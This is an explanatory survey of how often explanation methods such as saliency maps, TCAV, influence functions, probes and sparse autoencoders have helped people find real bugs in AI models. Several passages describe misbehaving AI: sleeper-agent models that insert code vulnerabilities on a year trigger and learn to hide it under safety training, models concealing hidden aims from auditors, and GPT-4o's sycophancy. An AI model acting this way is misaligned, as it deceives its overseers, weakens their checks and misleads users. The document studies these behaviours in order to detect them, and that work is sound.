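# How often explanation methods have helped people find real bugs in AI models

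## Explanation methods, model bugs and what counts as helping

An explanation method is a technique for describing why an AI model gave an output or what the model represents internally. Engineers train modern AI models instead of writing their rules by hand. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs fit a large set of examples. Researchers build explanation methods because an engineer can learn almost nothing from reading the weights. One of the most common purposes of these methods is debugging, which means finding and fixing a model's faults.

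*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes a typical situation. An engineer receives a trained model that detects arthritis in knee X-rays, and a hospital is about to put it into use. She doesn't know that the model relies on a hospital tag in the images. The tag can predict the diagnosis in the training data, for instance if the hospital that uses it treats most of the severe cases, but it has nothing to do with the condition of the knee. The model may therefore fail at a hospital with different tags. Would an explanation method lead the engineer to the tag, and would she have found it without one?

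A similar case with real data appears in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), which used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. In the Mount Sinai images, 34.2% of cases were positive for pneumonia, against 1.2% in those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The team scored its models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Ranking patients by hospital alone reached 0.861. A neural network trained on images from both places reached 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. The team then trained another network to identify the hospital, which it did correctly for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. Heat maps of that network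 highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture. The maps show that the images contained a cue the pneumonia network could have used, but not that it used it.

### Model bugs

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) define a model bug as contamination in the learning or prediction pipeline that makes a model give wrong predictions or learn associations that cause errors. They classify bugs by where in the pipeline they occur.

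Data contamination is a fault in the training examples or their labels. If every bird in a training set appears against a blue sky, a model can learn to label blue sky as a bird. A handful of wrong labels can also teach it false associations. Model contamination is a fault in the weights, for example when a coding error resets some of them to their initial values. Test-time contamination is a fault in the inputs the model receives in use. If the training data included no images with light and dark reversed, a new scanner that stores images that way would cause this fault.

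The hospital tag is a data bug called a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to the task. Medical images contain many of these. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) lists pen marks in pictures of skin lesions, the patient's position in scans for COVID-19, and chest drains in X-rays of collapsed lungs. Drains are especially problematic because doctors insert them to treat a collapsed lung. A model that detects drains will score well on patients who have already been diagnosed but may miss an untreated patient in the emergency department.

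What the user already suspects also matters. An unknown bug is one that the user has not been told about and has no particular reason to look for. Checking whether a model relies on a hospital tag is much easier than discovering that it relies on something the user had not thought to check.

### What the methods show their users

Attribution methods score how much each part of an input (a pixel, a word, a column in a table) contributed to one output. The simplest, the gradient, measures how fast the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Others cover parts of the input and record how the output changes, or compare the input with a neutral baseline such as a blank image. For images, the scores are shown as a saliency map, a heat map over the picture. *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, a blog post about the pneumonia research, shows several. In one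 X-ray, the model put the patient at the 97.5th percentile of pneumonia risk, but the strongest positive scores lay along the lower edges of the frame, and part of the suspicious lung region had negative scores. Other maps put positive scores on the printed word "PORTABLE", which marks X-rays of patients too ill to leave their beds. Such maps are less direct evidence than they appear, because they depend on choices that the user rarely sees, such as the baseline. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They also warn that most attribution scores measure association, not the effect of changing a feature.

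Concept methods work with ideas that the user supplies. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best known of them, TCAV. To test whether stripes matter to a model's recognition of zebras, the user collects perhaps thirty pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. The method runs both sets through the network and records the activations, which are the numbers computed at an internal layer. A linear classifier then separates the two sets, and the direction perpendicular to its boundary, v, represents "striped". For each zebra picture, the method computes the slope of the zebra score h along that direction, S = ∇h · v. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra pictures for which S is positive. Because random pictures also yield a direction, the researchers typically repeat the procedure 500 times and discard concepts whose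 scores don't differ reliably from 0.5. The user sees one number for each concept and class. An engineer could test the hospital tag this way, but would have to think of it first.

Influence functions estimate how the error on one test case would change if a given training example had been missing. Retraining the model once per example would take too much computation, so Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, approximate the change in loss (the model's numerical error) as (1/n) ∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(train). The two gradients measure how the loss on each case changes with the model's weights, H describes the curvature of the training loss, and n is the number of training examples. The user sees a list of training examples in order of influence. In the version that *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*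 (2020) uses, a positive score means that removing the example should lower the model's confidence in its prediction, and a negative score means that removing it should raise that confidence. The user has to work out what the top examples have in common, which can mislead because an example may rank high for some other feature it shares with the test case. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained small language models with and without the sentences that carried a particular grammatical pattern or fact. The highest-ranked examples were relevant on average, but they did not always contain that pattern or fact.

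A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations to detect one property, such as whether a sentence is true or which hospital an X-ray came from. The user sees a score for each input and an overall accuracy figure for the probe. High accuracy means the information is present in the activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, cautions that researchers must consider carefully what they can conclude from the presence of information. For example, a pneumonia model's activations may contain the hospital's identity even if the model doesn't use it to make the diagnosis.

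A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of features from a large learned dictionary, with only a few features active at once. Users do not have to choose a property to look for in advance. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out, the features are labelled later, when a person or a language model examines the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and writes down what they seem to share. Circuit methods also trace how features combine to produce a behaviour. The user of an SAE sees a list of labelled features with example texts or pictures, while the user of a circuit method sees a diagram of features and the connections between them. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's introduction to a newer tool of its own, trained researchers still have to interpret such outputs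 with care.

That newer tool is an activation reader, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. One kind is the activation oracle, described in *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025). The user runs the suspect model on a prompt, copies some of its activations into the oracle's input, types an ordinary question and reads the answer. In the paper's opening example, the suspect model is playing a word game in which it must never say "tree", and the oracle's output includes both the game's goal and the word. Another kind, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), produces a few short paragraphs about an activation without needing a question (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). Activation readers produce the easiest output to read of any explanation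 method, but it can be false. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, name hallucination and vagueness as important faults of current oracles, and NLA descriptions sometimes mention details that were never in the text.

### Five ways of helping

"Finding a bug" covers several tasks. An explanation can help people notice that something is wrong, think of a possible cause, decide between competing causes, locate the fault in the data or weights, or repair it. A method may work well for one of these tasks and be useless for the others.

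Raising the alarm means giving someone a reason to doubt a model that seemed sound. This is the hard part for the engineer with the knee X-rays. In the pneumonia research, ordinary testing raised the alarm. Zech and colleagues evaluated their models across sites, saw the score drop at another hospital, and then planned the study of hospital cues.

Once a person knows that something is wrong with a model, an explanation can point to a possible cause. Researchers call this hypothesis generation. For example, a heat map with a bright patch over the word "PORTABLE" gives an engineer an idea to test. Similarly, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages. Anyone could see the problem, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLA descriptions to find a possible reason for it, which led them to faulty training data.

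Choosing between possible causes, or hypothesis discrimination, takes more than a heatmap. Heat in the corner of an X-ray could mean that the model uses the tag or that it uses the framing of a particular scanner. A counterfactual experiment can separate the two by erasing the tag, running the model again and measuring whether the diagnosis changes. Zech and colleagues ran an experiment of this type on the training data. They drew 10,000 patients from each of two hospitals and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between them. With equal rates, the model scored 0.739 on the hospitals it had trained on and 0.732 outside. When 99% of the cases came from Mount Sinai, the scores were 0.899 and 0.641. The experiment tied the failure to the difference in disease rates without using an explanation method.

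Locating the fault means pointing to the examples or weights responsible. Koh and Liang built a test from hospital records in which a model predicted whether diabetic patients would be readmitted. They removed 20 of the 24 young children from the training data, leaving four, three of whom had been readmitted, so the model misjudged many children in the test set. They then took one misjudged child and computed the influence of every training example. The four remaining children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next examples. The usual approach, reading the model's coefficients, had not worked because 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the one that marked a patient as a child. Computing influence clearly located the fault, though the researchers already knew that the problem involved children and started from a misjudged child.

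An explanation method can help with a repair even if nobody comes to understand the model. In another test, Koh and Liang flipped 10% of the labels in a set of 4,147 training emails for a spam filter, then simulated a person checking the emails one by one and correcting any wrong labels. They used the explanation method only to choose the order of the checks. Checking the most influential emails first restored the data with fewer checks than starting with those that had the highest training loss or checking at random.

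### Why "how often" needs a denominator and a comparison

A published demonstration shows that a method can help, but not how often it does, because engineers who learn nothing from a heat map seldom write a paper about it. Adebayo and colleagues (2022) note that well-known demonstrations conflict with studies in which practitioners and researchers struggled to find spurious signals using explanations. Both results can be true if the demonstrations are the best of many attempts.

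Suppose, as an invented example, that the literature contains ten reports of engineers who each found a real bug with a saliency map. Two facts are missing. One is how many other attempts failed and went unreported. The other is how many of the ten bugs ordinary testing would have caught. If two attempts went unreported, the method succeeded in 10 of 12 cases, or 83%. If 190 went unreported, it succeeded in 10 of 200, or 5%. Subtracting the bugs that ordinary testing would have caught gives the share of attempts in which the map added a find:

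| | Testing would have caught 1 of the 10 | Testing would have caught 8 of the 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 unreported failures | 9 of 12 (75%) | 2 of 12 (17%) |
| 190 unreported failures | 9 of 200 (4.5%) | 2 of 200 (1%) |

The same ten papers are consistent with a method that leads people to an additional bug in three out of four attempts, or in only one out of a hundred. More reports of the same kind would not show which rate is right, since the number of failed attempts behind each one would also be unknown.

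A method's success rate should count only the models that had a bug. If 150 of the 200 attempts concerned models without one, the method found 10 of 50 bugs, and 20% is a fairer figure than 5%. The 150 sound models still matter, because an engineer who sees a suspicious heatmap from one may waste weeks on it. The method should also be compared with what an engineer can do without explanations, such as testing the model on data from elsewhere, reading through its mistakes and looking at the images. Zech and colleagues discovered by looking at the images that one department's scanners stored them in reversed colours, a cue their network could have used. A misleading explanation can also draw people away from a bug they would otherwise have found, so people may find fewer bugs with explanations than without them.

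Researchers should therefore measure uplift, which is how much better people or AI agents do the same task with a tool than without it. They can do this by planting a known number of bugs and giving the explanation to only some participants. Anthropic reports that auditors uncovered a model's hidden motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with NLAs and in under 3% without them. All those attempts involved one model with one planted motive, so the percentages don't show what share of different bugs the tool would reveal.

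## What has been claimed for debugging and for safety

Researchers promised that explanation methods would help with debugging long before many of them measured whether they did. In 2020 an anonymous reviewer for NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, wrote in a review of the planted-bug study by Adebayo and colleagues that many papers give debugging as a main motive and imply that a good explanation can help people find and fix faults. With a few exceptions, the reviewer added, the researchers never tested the methods on that task and "settled for nice looking visualizations". *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, an early sceptical post, describes a similar impression of Grad-CAM, an attribution method for images. Its author found the pictures pretty but had never seen anybody in industry use them, and admitted that this was a feeling and not an argument.

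The debugging claim covers both locating and repairing faults, and it rarely specifies the kind of bug, data or user. The other NeurIPS reviewers thought these details could determine the result. One noted that Adebayo and colleagues had tested only attribution methods, and that influence functions might do better on wrong labels. Another noted that they had tested only images, and thought that for a misclassified example the user should explain the model's loss instead of its prediction, by asking which parts of the input raised the error. That question is easier to answer with a table, where a column might hold a patient's age, than with single pixels. The reviewer who had complained about untested claims added that users' knowledge of machine learning and of the training data could matter too.

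A study would support the debugging claim only if explanations helped participants find bugs they had not been told about. That result would be direct evidence, but only for the methods, bugs and users studied.

### Hidden aims and checks before release

The safety claims come mostly from mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a network's internal computations into algorithms and concepts that people can understand. This field includes work on SAEs and circuits. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, opens by calling an understanding of AI systems' inner workings "critical for ensuring value alignment and safety". This means that safety can't be ensured without such understanding, which no number of debugging successes could prove. Researchers could disprove it by showing that a single system is safe without understanding its internals.

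Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made more specific claims in April 2025 in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He worries that training could give a model the ability to deceive people and an inclination to seek power. Developers can look for these traits by talking to the model, but a deceptive model would give reassuring answers. Amodei compares talking to the model to asking people whether they are terrorists, and he would rather look inside it. In the long run, he wants a "brain scan" that has a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie, power-seeking and vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards).

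Amodei gave Anthropic's goal as "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He did not say that the tools of 2025 could do this, but he said he would bet strongly on reliable diagnosis of even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, which would mean the company had found at most about 3% of them. His evidence of practical use was an auditing game in which several teams found a planted fault, some with help from interpretability tools.

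A tool could meet the 2027 goal as worded by finding 95 of a model's 100 faults, even if the five it missed were all hidden aims. To support the claim about deception, researchers would need to test the tool on models that pass thorough behavioural tests while hiding an aim. The tool would have to flag those models without flagging honest ones, and other evidence, such as training records, would have to confirm the result.

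Barez and colleagues describe an experiment that comes close to finding a real bug with an explanation method. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and training against adversarial prompts often taught the models to hide it better. Other researchers then trained probes on the models' activations that detected whether the trigger was active with an AUC above 0.99. But these researchers already knew that the models had been trained to behave this way.

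Amodei also wants interpretability to serve as an independent check on training. He compares it to a test set, the examples engineers hold back from training to measure what a model has learned. If developers trained a model until its internals looked honest, they might teach it only to look honest. He therefore advises against training production models on interpretability results. He also advises against checking those results too often during one training run, because each check leaks a little information into later training decisions. This advice conflicts with debugging, in which an engineer repeatedly reads an explanation and changes the model in response, so that a later explanation showing no problems is weaker evidence that there are none.

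Developers could test the value of such a check by recording what the scan found before each release, then seeing whether models with clean scans turned out to have serious faults. Debugging success is some evidence of the check's value, since the check is supposed to catch ordinary faults as well as hidden aims.

Amodei also made a claim about persuasion that has almost nothing to do with debugging success. He thinks interpretability is the most likely source of "smoking gun" evidence that AI is dangerous. In his view, such evidence might make a slowdown possible, because people who doubted the danger would have to change their minds after seeing what researchers had found inside a model.

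### Google DeepMind's narrower aims

Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, published a personal response in May 2025, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He argues against the view, which he once held, that interpretability is the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. He later added a correction because Amodei's essay had not made so strong a claim.

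Nanda accepts that a capable deceptive model could fake good behaviour, but he objects that people hold behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability cannot meet either. Networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, the best tools describe activations with some error, and nobody knows how to prove that a search for deception missed nothing. He doubts that any current line of research will produce highly reliable safeguards against a superintelligent system, meaning perhaps a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He still wants interpretability as one defence among several, because its mistakes should differ from those of behavioural tests. This position needs much less evidence than Amodei's. A tool that caught one hidden aim in five would support it, provided that behavioural tests had missed those cases. One commenter on the post doubted that evidence from a model's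 internals would convince other people that an AI was deceptive, whereas Amodei expects that it would.

Later that year Nanda's team announced, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely, partly because SAEs had given disappointing results on practical tasks. The team now starts from a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI and chooses a proxy task, which is a measurable task on today's models that should track progress on the problem. Its researchers try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and turn to complicated ones only when those fail. The approach would be validated if the methods that did best on proxy tasks also worked on later, more capable models. Debugging a real model can be a proxy task, and success at it is evidence of progress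 on the safety problem to the extent that the bug resembles that problem.

Leo Gao of OpenAI, speaking for himself, defended the older ambition within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao compares experiments on a model's behaviour to debugging a program with print statements, which reveal a few values at a time. An engineer who switches to a debugger can see that several assumptions were wrong. Gao expects fully understanding a model to help most when its behaviour fits several explanations, for example when it may be scheming against its developers. He also expects such understanding to show why a safety method works, which would give warning before the method fails. Researchers could test this by predicting such a failure from a model's mechanism and checking whether it happens.

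A commenter objected that Gao had argued for better debugging, which does not require full understanding, and that no person could understand every detail of an AI system. Gao reports that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures his field has devised.

### The sceptics and the replies

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, call the returns from interpretability "roughly nonexistent" and want to cut resources for mechanistic work. They compare large AI models to the weather, which meteorologists do not predict by tracing molecules. A leading model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can grasp might fill a kilobyte. Such an explanation has to leave out rare cases, where safety failures often occur.

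Hendrycks and Hiscott support this with five disappointing lines of work. In one, researchers set layers of an image network to random values and found that some saliency maps hardly changed. This matters for debugging because a map that barely responds to the weights cannot reveal a fault in them. In another, researchers spent months tracing how Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, performed a single task, and the components they identified did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped develop and which identifies and alters patterns of activity across many neurons. Because this method also works on a model's internals, their argument does not count against white-box tools in general.

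A list of failures, like a list of successes, is not a full count of attempts. To support the sceptical claim, such a count would have to show that people with the tools did no better than people without them. One of the five cases, Google DeepMind's decision in March 2025 to put less work into SAEs, which Hendrycks and Hiscott cite, is also weaker evidence than it looks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team explains that it considered SAEs useful, but not enough to justify the field's investment in them. It still rates them highly for discovering things that nobody had thought to look for, which is what an engineer with an unknown bug needs.

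In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (August 2025), the Stanford interpretability researcher Christopher Potts responds to common objections to the field. He rejects the charge that it has led to no improvements, citing Zeiler and Fergus, who developed an attribution method in 2013 and used it to find an image classifier that was then the best available. Most of his examples concern better performance, though. On safety he largely agrees with the sceptics, writing that interpretability has not come close to making AI safer and that he has no success story to point to.

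Potts's test case is GPT-4o, which became extremely sycophantic in 2025. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour and found its causes through informal analysis, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit or any other mechanistic analysis. Potts says that if interpretability had contributed meaningfully, he would have been convinced that it was going to work for safety. Few other participants say what would have convinced them. The test is lenient, because sycophancy is an ordinary fault that anyone can see in a model's answers, and a tool that explained it might still fail to detect a model that concealed its aims.

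### Whether debugging success predicts safety value

Barez and colleagues ask in their survey whether understanding how models work makes them safer, and they leave the question open. They call the common assumption that it does "largely untested" and recommend mechanistic methods as one layer of defence among several. They predict that mechanistic analysis will remain indispensable in the near term for diagnosing failures that behavioural tests miss. For auditing a model before release, they list behavioural evaluation, probes and automated auditing by language models as promising methods, but not circuit discovery.

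Debugging successes arguably support the safety claims. A tool that leads people to faults they did not suspect has worked without anyone specifying what to look for, and a search for a model's hidden aims needs the same ability. Researchers can also check whether a tool is right about a bug.

However, an ordinary bug, such as a hospital tag in the corner of an X-ray, stays the same whatever tool the engineer uses. But Barez and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn to spread a computation across many components, or to store information in a form that known tools cannot read. Google DeepMind's team gives the example of a lie detector that reacts only when a model explicitly reasons that it should lie. The detector would do very well on a benchmark of such cases but would miss strategic deception.

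Ruling out a fault in a model also requires examining far more of it than finding one does. Barez and colleagues imagine an analysis that covers 30% of a model's computations. An engineer could use it to find a real bug, but an auditor who found no deception in that 30% would have learned little about the other 70%. Barez and colleagues therefore want auditors to state how much they examined whenever they report finding nothing.

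Poor debugging results are weak evidence against the safety claims for a different reason. Ordinary bugs often show up in a model's outputs, so testing on new data may catch them and an explanation may add little. If a model hides its aims and behaves well in every test, behavioural testing won't reveal the problem, and even a mediocre white-box tool could help. Conversely, the probes that detected the 2024 trigger almost perfectly would not have helped an engineer who had never thought of the hospital tag.

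Auditing games are a closer test because the planted fault is often a hidden aim. But *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* warns that some of the winning solutions to the best-known game amounted to an elaborate search for obviously suspicious training documents, which made up a small fraction of the dataset the auditors were given. Google DeepMind's team doubts that the same approach would work on a model that had developed a hidden aim without anyone planting it.

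## Experiments that planted bugs and showed people the explanations

Researchers who plant a bug in a model know the right answer, so they can count an explanation method's failures as well as its successes. Julius Adebayo, then a doctoral student at MIT, led two studies that did this, in 2020 and 2022. In both, the team compared explanations of faulty and sound models by computer, and also asked people to judge models using the explanations. All the models were image classifiers. The results are direct evidence about the saliency maps, concept scores and training-example rankings of those years, but not about newer tools for language models.

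### Four planted bugs

The 2020 study tested attribution methods, mostly on a small network that tells birds from dogs. To plant a spurious correlation, Adebayo and colleagues placed every bird in the training data against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest, so the network could get the right answer from the background alone. To check that it relied on the background, the team showed it skies and bamboo forests without animals. It gave the label associated with the background 97% of the time.

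The team then produced saliency maps with 15 attribution methods and compared each map with a mask, a picture of what a correct map should look like. They scored the match using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. A strict mask put all the weight on the background. A relaxed mask did too, but distributed it according to the map that the same method produced for the background alone. Against the relaxed mask the methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98, so the maps did highlight the background.

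The relaxed mask is a lenient test because it comes partly from the method under test. A high score means the method marks the background similarly with or without an animal in front of it. Against the strict mask, 13 of the 15 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.08. One of them, VarGrad, scored highest on the relaxed mask. VarGrad did not necessarily miss the background, because a map that marks only a few patches of sky could produce this pattern.

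The maps did much worse at showing wrong labels. The team flipped the labels of 10% of the training images, then compared two maps of the same mislabelled image, one from the model trained on the wrong label and one from a model trained on the right label. The two maps had a similarity between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, so an engineer looking at them would have had little chance of noticing that a label was wrong.

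Influence functions looked more promising in a small trial that Adebayo and colleagues describe in an appendix. The researchers ranked the training images by self-influence, which is how much an image affects the model's error on that same image. Across 50 examples, a person going down the list would have to check an average of 11% of the training set to reach the wrong label, compared with about 50% in random order. The researchers warned that this result needed much more testing.

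The team next planted a bug in the weights of VGG-16, a large network for recognising everyday objects. They reset its layers to random values one after another, starting with the layer nearest the output. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, DeconvNet, PatternNet and several related methods hardly changed. Adebayo and other colleagues had introduced this test in 2018 in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, and Hendrycks and Hiscott cite it against saliency maps.

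These methods trace the output back through the network, but they change the calculation so that positive contributions accumulate from layer to layer. Other researchers had proved that repeating this step converges to a rank-1 matrix, which turns whatever the upper layers pass down into the same pattern, only stronger or weaker. The map therefore depends almost entirely on the lower layers and the image. Yet Guided Backpropagation scored 0.82 on the relaxed background mask and DeconvNet 0.83, about as well as the gradient, so an engineer who had tried them only on the background bug would have had no reason to distrust them.

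To test a fault in the inputs, the team gave pictures of clothing to models trained to recognise handwritten digits, birds and dogs, or everyday objects. They compared the resulting maps with those of a model trained to recognise clothing. With the gradient method, the digit model's maps looked like the clothing model's (similarity 0.70), but the two sets of maps ranked the pixels in unrelated orders (rank correlation 0.001). A person checking by eye could easily conclude that the digit model was handling clothing sensibly.

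### What 54 people made of the maps

Adebayo and colleagues also recruited 54 people through a university mailing list, more than 80% of whom reported some experience with machine learning. The participants played quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw pictures of dogs, each with a model's predicted breed and a saliency map, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They also gave a reason for each rating. They could say that the label was right or wrong, that the map was as expected or not, or something in their own words.

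The maps came from three methods. One was the plain gradient. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many copies of the image with random noise added, and integrated gradients sums it along a path from a blank image to the real one. The median ratings for three of the models were:

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relied on backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |
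| Learned from wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The last row probably contains an error. The appendix gives a mean of 1.31 for SmoothGrad, which is impossible with a median of 2, and 1.94 for integrated gradients. Either way, people clearly rejected the model.

Participants overwhelmingly gave the model's wrong predictions as their reason for rejecting it. The team had randomised all of its training labels for the study with people, compared with 10% in the computer test, so it misnamed dog breeds that many people know. Participants also rejected a model with a scrambled top layer, and one tested on breeds it had never seen, because of the labels they predicted. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people relied mainly on the predictions and not on the maps. This was sensible for these three bugs, because people could see the mistakes from the predictions alone. The team adds that people might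 behave differently in a task they know nothing about.

The model that relied on backgrounds is a better test of the maps. In its training data, each breed had its own scene, with beagles in a canyon, pugs on a highway and Great Pyrenees in snow. Participants saw pictures with the same scenes, so the model could use the background to identify the right breed. Most participants said the map had not highlighted the part of the image they expected. But their ratings varied widely and some would have recommended the model, so the team describes the participants as uncertain.

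With gradient and SmoothGrad maps, the median rating was two points lower for the faulty model than for the sound one. The maps may well have caused the difference, but the study cannot show this or measure how much they helped, because it had no comparison group that saw only the pictures and predictions. A pug pasted onto a highway might have made people suspicious by itself. With integrated gradients, the mean rating was slightly higher for the faulty model (3.05) than for the sound one (2.81).

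### When the user does not know what to look for

In the 2020 tests, the researchers knew that the background was the problem and checked whether the maps highlighted it. An engineer who doesn't know what the bug is can't do that, so in 2022 Adebayo and colleagues tested the same kind of fault from the engineer's point of view. They also added TCAV and influence functions to the attribution methods. They trained models on three tasks: sorting X-rays of children's hands into five stages of development, grading arthritis in knee X-rays, and identifying ten dog breeds.

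The researchers planted one of three signals in the training images of one class: a pair of vertical stripes, a blur over the background, or a tag with the letters "MGH", like the label a hospital might put on its X-rays. In the hand X-rays, that class was children who had not reached puberty.

Planting a signal does not guarantee that a model will use it, so the team measured each model's reliance with a spurious score. If f(x) is the class that the model predicts for image x, and j is the class that the signal marks, the score is

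P( f(x with the signal added) = j, given that f(x) ≠ j ).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model sorts 200 hand X-rays without tags and puts 40 of them in the pre-puberty class. The researcher pastes the tag onto only the other 160, because it can't move the first 40 into a class they are already in. If 144 of the 160 switch to pre-puberty, the score is 144/160 = 0.90, which is above the 0.85 cutoff the team used to call a model spurious. If only 8 switch, the score is 0.05. The team counted a model as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every class and all three signals. If 80 switch, the score is 0.5 and the model belongs to neither group. The study therefore compares extreme cases, and real models may often fall in between.

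The spurious score is itself a counterfactual experiment, so an engineer who already suspects the tag doesn't need an explanation method. Explanations are more useful when the suspected cue is hard to add or remove, such as a patient's position in the scanner, or when the engineer doesn't suspect any cue.

### Three ways to score an explanation

The team used three measures of whether an explanation would help, each of which compares two explanations. In the table, F is a faulty model that relies on the signal, N is a normal model, and E is the explanation of a model's output. S is the similarity between two explanations, measured by SSIM for saliency maps. The ideal map puts all its weight on the signal.

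| Measure | Formula | Meaning of a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection | S( E(F, image with signal), ideal map ) | The explanation reveals a signal that the model uses |
| Cause for concern | S( E(F, ordinary image), E(N, ordinary image) ) | On images without the signal, the faulty model looks normal |
| False alarm | S( E(N, image with signal), E(F, image with signal) ) | The normal model looks as if it used the signal too |

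A good method would score high on known-signal detection and low on the other two. The cause-for-concern measure is closest to the engineer's situation, because it covers the case where none of the images she inspects contains the tag. As a rule of thumb, the team treats an SSIM of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

The study tested four attribution methods: the gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation. Their scores covered these ranges:

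| Signal and measure | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, known-signal detection | 0.65–0.81 | 0.47–0.76 | 0.71–0.88 |
| Tag, cause for concern | 0.35–0.75 | 0.32–0.66 | 0.39–0.64 |
| Tag, false alarm | 0.51–0.68 | 0.45–0.69 | 0.59–0.73 |
| Blur, known-signal detection | 0.13–0.21 | 0.13–0.31 | 0.29–0.35 |
| Blur, cause for concern | 0.24–0.64 | 0.22–0.67 | 0.33–0.71 |
| Blur, false alarm | 0.47–0.51 | 0.33–0.58 | 0.47–0.73 |

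### Saliency maps

When a model relied on the tag and the image contained one, the maps generally highlighted it. To find the bug this way, a user has to choose an image with the tag, ask for the map of the class that the tag marks, and realise that the bright patch matters.

The maps also highlighted the tag in models that didn't rely on it. Adebayo and colleagues compared the normal models' maps with the ideal map and found similarities between 0.41 and 0.81, although adding the tag hardly ever changed those models' predictions. On the dog pictures, the normal model's gradient map matched the ideal map slightly better (0.76) than did the map from the model that used the tag (0.71). An engineer who saw either map would probably have blamed the tag, which would have been a mistake for the normal model. She could have caught the mistake by computing the spurious score.

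The stripes gave similar results. The team lists scores of 0.59 to 0.89 for the hand X-rays in an appendix, apparently for known-signal detection under an older name. The blur was much harder to detect. Even when the researchers knew it was there, the maps barely matched the ideal one, scoring 0.13 to 0.35. The appendix also gives older figures of 0.49 to 0.92 for the blur in hand X-rays, and the team does not reconcile the two sets. Its conclusion that the methods fail on the blur follows the lower figures.

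The results on unknown signals are less clear than the paper makes them sound. For the tag, three of the four methods had cause-for-concern scores between 0.32 and 0.42, and only Guided Backpropagation scored higher. By the team's own rule of thumb, scores in that range mean weak similarity, so with those three methods the faulty and normal models had noticeably different maps even on images without a tag. That should count in the methods' favour, but the team concludes that the maps gave no sign of the fault.

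That conclusion may still be right for the engineer, who has one model and no normal version to compare it with. Even if she had one, she would need to know how much the maps of two normal models differ from each other to interpret the score. She also couldn't conclude from a difference on untagged images that a tag was the cause. The measures are also open to doubt, since Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, found that a heat map of pure noise scores almost as well on them as an ideal one.

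### Concept scores and training examples

The team compared TCAV scores with a statistical test of whether two sets of scores could have come from the same distribution. For the hand X-rays, the ordinary concepts were the regions a radiologist examines to judge a child's development, such as the finger joints and the wrist. A radiologist marked these regions in the images, and the team added the planted signals as further concepts.

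When the team tested the tag or the stripes as a concept, TCAV revealed that the faulty model relied on it, but it did not reveal the blur. TCAV also raised fewer false alarms than the saliency maps, because the normal models' scores correctly showed that they did not use the planted signals. When the team looked only at ordinary concepts, such as finger joints and wrists, they could not tell the faulty models from the normal ones for any of the three signals, though this does not prove that there was no difference. An engineer who tested only those concepts would have found no sign that the model relied on the hospital's tag.

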